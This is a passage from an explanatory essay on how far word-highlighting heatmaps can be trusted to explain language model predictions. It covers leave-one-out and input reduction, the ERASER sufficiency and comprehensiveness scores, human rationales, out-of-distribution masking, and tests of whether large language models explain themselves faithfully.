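By this standard, Feng and colleagues, with 200 examples per task, could reliably detect a gap of about 14 points. Jain and colleagues, with 100, could detect a gap of about 19, and Sugawara and colleagues, with 20, only a gap of nearly 40. These figures are larger than the margins of error because a true gap equal to the margin would reach significance only about half the time.

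Asking more people about the same fragments adds less information than the number of judgements suggests. If m people judge each fragment and their answers have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judgements is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Atanasova and colleagues had three workers per case and a kappa of 0.81, which we can use as a rough estimate of ρ. Their 3,000 judgements on each group of 1,000 cases were therefore equivalent to about 1,145 independent ones. Extra readers also make each label more reliable. If three people each make independent errors 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. But for estimating how often models and people disagree, money is usually better spent on new fragments than on more readers.

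## What the mismatches say about trusting a heatmap

A heatmap shows the whole text with some words coloured, and readers can take the colours to mean at least three things:

- Removing this word would lower the model's confidence.
- These words alone would lead the model to the same prediction.
- A person would give these words as the reason for the label.

A leave-one-out heatmap measures only the effect of removing one word from one version of the text. The reduced-input studies do not contradict that measurement, but they show that a word's importance can change when another word is removed. In the QuickBooks question, for example, the most important word became the least important after a single deletion.

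The studies also do not show that the highlighted words alone would fail to preserve the prediction. Feng and colleagues found that leftovers such as "did" were enough to preserve it, but the highlighted words might have been enough too, since a text can contain several sets of words that each do so. The leftovers do show that the model did not need every highlighted word to reach its answer.

In the 2018 experiment, crowd workers judged the words left after input reduction, not highlighted words. Their poor results contradict the assumption that an input sufficient for a model will make sense to a person. When people read high-scoring words instead, as in the FRESH experiment, they could usually classify film reviews, but on MultiRC they did little better than with random passages.

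### When either of two words is enough

A heatmap and input reduction can disagree even if the model has done nothing wrong. Take the premise "A man is asleep in bed" and the hypothesis "The man is awake and running". Either "awake" or "running" is enough to contradict the premise. Suppose that a model with three labels responds like this:

| Which of the two words remain | Confidence in "contradiction" |
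|---|---|
| both | 0.95 |
| only "awake" | 0.94 |
| only "running" | 0.94 |
| neither | 0.33 |

Removing either "awake" or "running" lowers the model's confidence only from 0.95 to 0.94. Leave-one-out therefore gives each word an importance of 0.01, and a heatmap with a fixed colour scale leaves both almost blank. But removing both words lowers the confidence to 0.33. If input reduction deletes "awake" first, the importance of "running" rises to 0.94 − 0.33 = 0.61, so input reduction will probably keep "running" to the end. The reduced input would then consist of a word that the heatmap barely coloured. A person would also call "running" a contradiction, so this reduced input still supports the predicted label.

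A relative colour scale creates a different problem, because it can give the most colour to a word that hardly matters. If "man" had an importance of only 0.03, it would still get 60% of the total colour, and the other two words would get 20% each.

Some methods avoid the near-zero scores by averaging over different orders of removal. Removing either word lowers confidence by 0.01 if it goes first and by 0.61 if it goes second, so each word scores an average of 0.31. The two scores add up to 0.62, the whole fall in confidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this property completeness and notes that methods designed to have it trivially pass any test of it. But two words that have no effect unless both are present would also score 0.31 each, because the first removal lowers confidence by 0.62 and the second has no effect. The same pair of colours can therefore mean that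 either word is enough on its own or that both are needed.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores

Two scores from DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark separate these cases. Both compare the model's confidence in its original prediction, y, before and after a change to the input, x. The rationale, r, could be, for instance, the highest-scoring words in a heatmap.

sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | r alone)

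comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x without r)

A good rationale has low sufficiency, meaning the model loses little confidence when given only the rationale, and high comprehensiveness, meaning the model loses a lot of confidence when the rationale is removed.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "running" | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "awake" and "running" | 0.00 | 0.62 |

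"Running" does very well on sufficiency and very badly on comprehensiveness. The same can happen with any reduced input, because input reduction keeps words that preserve the prediction without testing what the model would predict from the deleted words alone.

High scores don't prove that an explanation is good either. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that simple methods can reach nearly perfect scores without producing more faithful rationales, and concludes that the scores are unsuitable as benchmarks.

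### Human rationales often score poorly

If these scores measured good reasons, the words that people mark as reasons should score well. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan tested this on six datasets with four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa. They reversed the sufficiency scale, so that 1 is the best possible value for both scores.

Human rationales often scored poorly, and the scores depended heavily on the model. RoBERTa was the most accurate of the four models, but on five of the six datasets human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). Their comprehensiveness with RoBERTa ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5.

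Some low scores came from what the annotators had marked. In one abusive Wikipedia comment, an annotator marked one insult but missed another. The marked insult had a sufficiency of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, the same pattern as "running". In a FEVER example about the release date of the album *No Way Out*, the human rationale omitted the album's title and had a sufficiency of 0.005. The researchers count this as the annotator's mistake, though a person who also read the claim would probably have guessed which album the evidence was about.

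Other scores were misleading because of the model. Annotators had no insult to mark in a harmless comment, so they left the rationale empty. The empty rationale still had a sufficiency of 0.971, because the model labelled blank text "no attack". The researchers therefore recommend comparing every score with the result for an empty input. In the example with the sleeping man, an empty input lowers confidence by 0.62 and keeping only "running" lowers it by 0.01, so "running" recovers 0.61 of the 0.62, or 98%. After this correction, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than blank text.

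Sufficiency can also penalise a rationale for correcting the model. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, describe a MultiRC passage in which Susan calls her five friends about a birthday party. A model wrongly rejected "5" as the number of people she called, but accepted it when given only the sentences that annotators had marked. Sufficiency measures confidence in the original prediction, so the human rationale would score badly here because it changed the model's answer to the correct one.

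This happened often enough to affect accuracy. BERT answered 68% of the MultiRC questions correctly with the full passage and 74% with only the human rationales. Of the 26% it got wrong with the rationales, it got 27% right with the full passage. So using only the rationales corrected about 13% of all answers and made about 7% wrong.

On some tasks, a good reason is not meant to be enough without the rest of the input. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, used commonsense questions with explanations that people had written in full sentences. A model that saw only the explanation and the answer options chose correctly 68.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for a model that also saw the question. A few highlighted words are unlikely to do better than explanations in full sentences, so a low sufficiency score on such a task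 is weak evidence that the highlighted words are a poor reason.

### Does the score come from the data or from chance?

Researchers calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness by running the model on text with words missing. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that the results are partly accidental when the model has never trained on such text.

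Hase and colleagues reject a simpler version of this objection, made by other researchers, that when confidence falls, nobody can tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar input. They reply that for a given trained model the cause is unambiguous, because someone replaced the words and the prediction changed. Their concern is that people expect a heatmap to reflect what the model learned from its data about which words are evidence for which label. On unfamiliar inputs, the prediction also depends on the model's random starting values, the order of the training examples and the settings its designers chose. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, because they convey a different kind of information from what people expect. They present this as a claim about a typical person and acknowledge that expectations vary.

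Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with the mask token, a placeholder for a missing word, and records how much the predicted probability drops. Because each input is a single word, every masked input is identical, and none of the training examples contained the placeholder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models from two training runs both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one gives the placeholder 0.50 and the other gives it 0.94, the importance of "good" is 0.45 in the first model and 0.01 in the second. The two models can therefore produce very different heatmaps even if they agree on every real word.

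The researchers trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on textual entailment and on film-review sentiment, then compared five ways of removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. The choice of method changed accuracy considerably, even though each method removed the same words. With BERT on film reviews, setting a word's embedding to zero gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than using the mask token. Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because the new words added meanings of their own.

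The best filler also depends on the task. The mask token was one of the two best options in these tests, but Carton and colleagues found that it lowered BERT's accuracy on human rationales more than deletion did. In both studies, the differences nearly disappeared once the models had trained on incomplete text.

Hase and colleagues propose that training as the remedy. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps the label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on full text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on incomplete text rose by up to 22.9 points. The random choice matters because a model might otherwise learn to predict the label from which words were kept. When Carton and colleagues trained BERT on human rationales, it classified almost 100% of the rationales from an entailment dataset correctly, probably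 because annotators had followed different instructions for each label, so their choice of words gave it away.

The next table shows how this training changed the entailment scores, in percentage points of confidence. Integrated gradients, a common heatmap method like LIME, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score.

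| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, retrained model | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

These figures show directly whether the highlighted words are enough on their own. The ordinary model's confidence fell by an average of 20 points when only LIME's highest-scoring words were left, and by 44 when only those of integrated gradients were. Yet random search found equally short sets of words that made the model slightly more confident than the full text did. So the words a heatmap highlights are often not the ones that best preserve the prediction.

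The negative score for random search is also relevant to input reduction, which likewise searches for words that keep the model confident. After retraining, the best sets that random search found lowered the model's confidence by 15 points. Such sets seem to be easy to find in entailment examples largely because the ordinary model is unfamiliar with incomplete text. On the four datasets with longer documents, where the researchers always left the question or claim in place, retraining changed the sufficiency scores for random search by less than 5 points but had a larger effect on comprehensiveness. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, the comprehensiveness score fell from 55.8 to 31.6, so removing the "important" words looked almost twice as damaging in the ordinary model.

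Retraining produces a different model, so someone who has to explain a system already in use cannot learn much about it from a heatmap of the retrained one. Hase and colleagues also say that their training may not completely remove the influence of chance, and they leave measuring its effect on explanations to later work.

### Gentler changes and stricter definitions

Another response is to disturb the input less. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes soft masking, which sets only some of the numbers in a word's embedding to zero. In the sufficiency test, each number has a 70% chance of being kept if the word's importance is 0.7, and a 10% chance if it is 0.1. *Noiser* (2025) uses soft masking for large language models because removing whole words treats everything in a rationale as equally important.

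But soft masking may only reduce the problem, because a model that wasn't trained on inputs with missing words wasn't trained on words with a third of their numbers missing either. Huang and Chan point out another flaw. A heatmap that gives most words a high score leaves more of the input intact than one that gives most words a low score, and it may get a better result for that reason alone. They control how much of the input remains by raising all the scores in a heatmap to the same power, which keeps their order.

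*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* treats the conflict as general: gradients do not measure changes of the size readers have in mind. Masking does, but it is valid only if the model saw masked text during training.

*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) uses a stricter test, under which a set of features is a sufficient reason for a prediction only if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. The one-word question "did" would almost certainly fail this test. It gave the Tesla program's answer when the rest of the question was blank, but "When did Astor invest?" also contains "did" and should get a different answer.

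However, "whatever values" includes nonsensical combinations, and any prediction might be changed by one of them. Amir and colleagues therefore count only realistic inputs, which requires a second program to identify them. For a decision tree, a program can quickly find a set of features from which nothing more can be removed. They prove that if the program must also use a neural network to check which inputs are realistic, the task becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

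### Is the model or the heatmap at fault?

When a leave-one-out heatmap does not highlight "Broncos", Feng and colleagues attribute this to a fault in the model. They add that leave-one-out would miss a fault that appears only after several other words are removed.

Carter and colleagues make a similar argument about images. They say that if a network relies only on pixels that mean nothing to people, a faithful explanation should show those pixels. It would be wrong to reject the explanation for looking like nonsense.

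The argument is sound, but the pixels that were enough for the network in the experiment may not be the ones it relies on when given the whole image. The chosen pixels also depend on the search method. Two versions of the procedure found different sets of pixels in the same photographs, and one version's were mostly at the edges. For the network ResNet20, many of the chosen pixels lay along the bottom border only because of how the program broke ties. An explanation can therefore look strange because of the search method as well as the model.

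In the example with the sleeping man, the model makes a sensible prediction, and leave-one-out correctly shows that removing one word changes little. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from the pale colours that "awake" and "running" did not matter.

Choosing the heatmap method that people find most convincing can hide the faults that a heatmap should reveal. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that scored well on test images but based its decisions on rulers, which dermatologists place beside spots they already suspect. A faithful heatmap would colour the ruler, and doctors would probably find it absurd. If the developers asked those doctors to compare it with a method that always colours the spot, the doctors would prefer the second. Nobody would then have any warning that the classifier might miss a cancer photographed without a ruler.

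Developers take the same risk with text when they judge heatmaps by their overlap with human rationales. If the model bases its prediction on "Friday", adjusting the heatmap to highlight "loved" instead makes it less accurate. Training the model to rely on "loved" is different because developers can test whether it worked by changing the day of the week, which should no longer affect the model's predictions.

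### Asking the model to redact its reasons

A large language model can also explain its predictions by naming the important words or blacking them out. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) checks such explanations against the models' behaviour. For film reviews, the test has three steps.

1. The model labels the review.
2. It rewrites the review with a redaction marker in place of the most important words, so that nobody could determine the sentiment without them.
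3. In a new session, it labels the redacted review and may answer "unknown".

The explanation counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the sentiment in the last step. The new session prevents the model from reusing its earlier answer. The researchers used only examples that the model had labelled correctly at first.

This tests comprehensiveness. In the earlier example, a model that redacted only "running" would fail because "awake" would still reveal the label. Redacting the whole text would pass the test but give a useless explanation, although the researchers did not see this happen.

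The results for five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families varied by model, task and type of explanation. On film reviews, redaction worked best for Falcon 40B, while listing the important words worked best for Mistral 7B. For the largest Llama 2 model, the most faithful explanation was a rewrite of the review meant to make the model give the opposite label. The same Llama model listed the important words faithfully on textual entailment and on simple questions about where people are, but not on film reviews. Rewording the prompts made little difference to its results. Madsen and colleagues conclude that users should not trust such explanations in general. They also note that a failed test does not prove that a model cannot explain itself, since another prompt might work.

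A control that redacts random words would make the passes easier to interpret, because a model might answer "unknown" when the input contains many redaction markers, whichever words they replace.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried to train models to explain their predictions more faithfully. They asked two Tulu 2 models, which are based on Llama 2, to name the most important word. Before training, replacing that word with the marker seldom changed the prediction. To make training examples, the researchers used leave-one-out to find the word whose removal lowered the model's confidence most.

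| Share of one-word explanations that changed the prediction | 7B model, before training | 7B model, after | 13B model, before | 13B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short posts | 0.120 | 0.300 | 0.140 | 0.255 |
| Textual entailment | 0.199 | 0.457 | 0.177 | 0.299 |
| News topics | 0.248 | 0.199 | 0.185 | 0.281 |

The scores before training are better than they look. The words that leave-one-out selected changed the smaller model's sentiment prediction only 34% of the time, and the larger model's 30%. Leave-one-out selects the word that lowers confidence most, so with two labels, hardly any other single word could change the prediction when that one didn't. An untrained model that scored 0.120 therefore named a decisive word in about a third of the cases where one existed. After training, the smaller model came close to the 34% limit.

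Training also changed the models that the explanations describe. In Doi and colleagues' figures, accuracy on news topics fell from 75.0% to 53.2% for the smaller model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the larger one after training to name important words, although they report no significant drop in accuracy. If a model's predictions become less stable, removing one word will change them more often, so part of the gain may not reflect better explanations.

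Models trained to name important words in short posts also improved somewhat on new tasks, entailment and news topics. But the training answers came from leave-one-out, so at best the models learned to put a leave-one-out heatmap into words. That training would not teach them to mention "awake" or "running" when either word alone is enough.

### Recent tests on large language models

To explain a large language model's longer answers, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces how the prompt influences the answer through the reasoning that the model writes first. The paper compares this method with five existing ones that score the prompt directly, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters. The tests removed parts of the prompt in each method's order of importance and measured how quickly the output changed. The new method won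 all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets, by 11% on average. This is good evidence that it better predicts the effect of removing text, but it does not show whether people would consider the highlighted text a reason for the answer.

A model's memory can make a relevant passage look unimportant. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests whether sentences in the input influence what a model writes. For biographies, removing the sentences each method selected had a limited effect, because a model can write plausible text from memory. As with "awake" and "running", the information is available twice, but here the second copy is inside the model. If a model assigns 95% probability to a footballer's birthplace with the relevant sentence and 94% without it, a leave-one-out heatmap barely highlights the sentence,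 even though it fully supports the answer.

A heatmap can also score well on the same tests by finding only the most obvious words. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaced the most influential words with spaces and measured how far accuracy fell. It reports large falls for integrated gradients on a hate-speech dataset, but notes that the method often picked out a few explicit slurs and missed words that mattered in context. A moderator who saw only those highlights might not understand why the rest of the post was hateful.

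Average scores can also hide differences between groups of people. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six heatmap methods on four BERT-based models and GPT-2, using pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital". All six methods could be significantly more faithful for one gender than for the other, even when the models had trained only on balanced data.

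### What to conclude from the highlighted words

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels "We saw it on Friday and loved every minute" positive, and a leave-one-out heatmap shows "loved" in deep blue. The user can conclude that the classifier would be less confident about this review without "loved". That is reassuring, because "loved" is also a good reason for the label. But the classifier could also be using "Friday", which can stay pale if "loved" is a strong enough clue.

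A prediction can also be wrong even when the highlights look sensible. A classifier might label "I would have loved this film if I had slept through it" positive and highlight "loved". The word supports that label when read alone, but the full sentence is negative. Hase and colleagues warn that even a good heatmap shows only what the model has learned, which may be wrong.

If the heatmap shows "Friday" in deep blue instead, the user should not dismiss it as broken. The user can check it by changing "Friday" to "Tuesday". The new review is as natural as the old one, so any change in confidence is unlikely to come from unfamiliar input. If confidence drops sharply, the classifier is responding to the day of the week and deserves less trust, even though it got this review right. If confidence stays the same, the colour may have come from the gap that the deleted word left, or the classifier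 may treat both days alike. Some highlighted words, such as "not" and "but", look meaningless and support no label alone, but they can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so people should judge them in context.

A word that seems essential but is pale in the heatmap needs a different check. If several words support the same label, as "awake" and "running" do, the user can remove them all together. If the word identifies who or what a question is about, changing it is more informative than deleting it. In the question about where the Broncos practised, the user could replace "Broncos" with "Panthers". A model that uses the team's name should then answer with the San Jose State facility. If it still answers "Stanford University", the heatmap correctly left "Broncos" blank, and the model found the correct answer to the original question without using the team's name.
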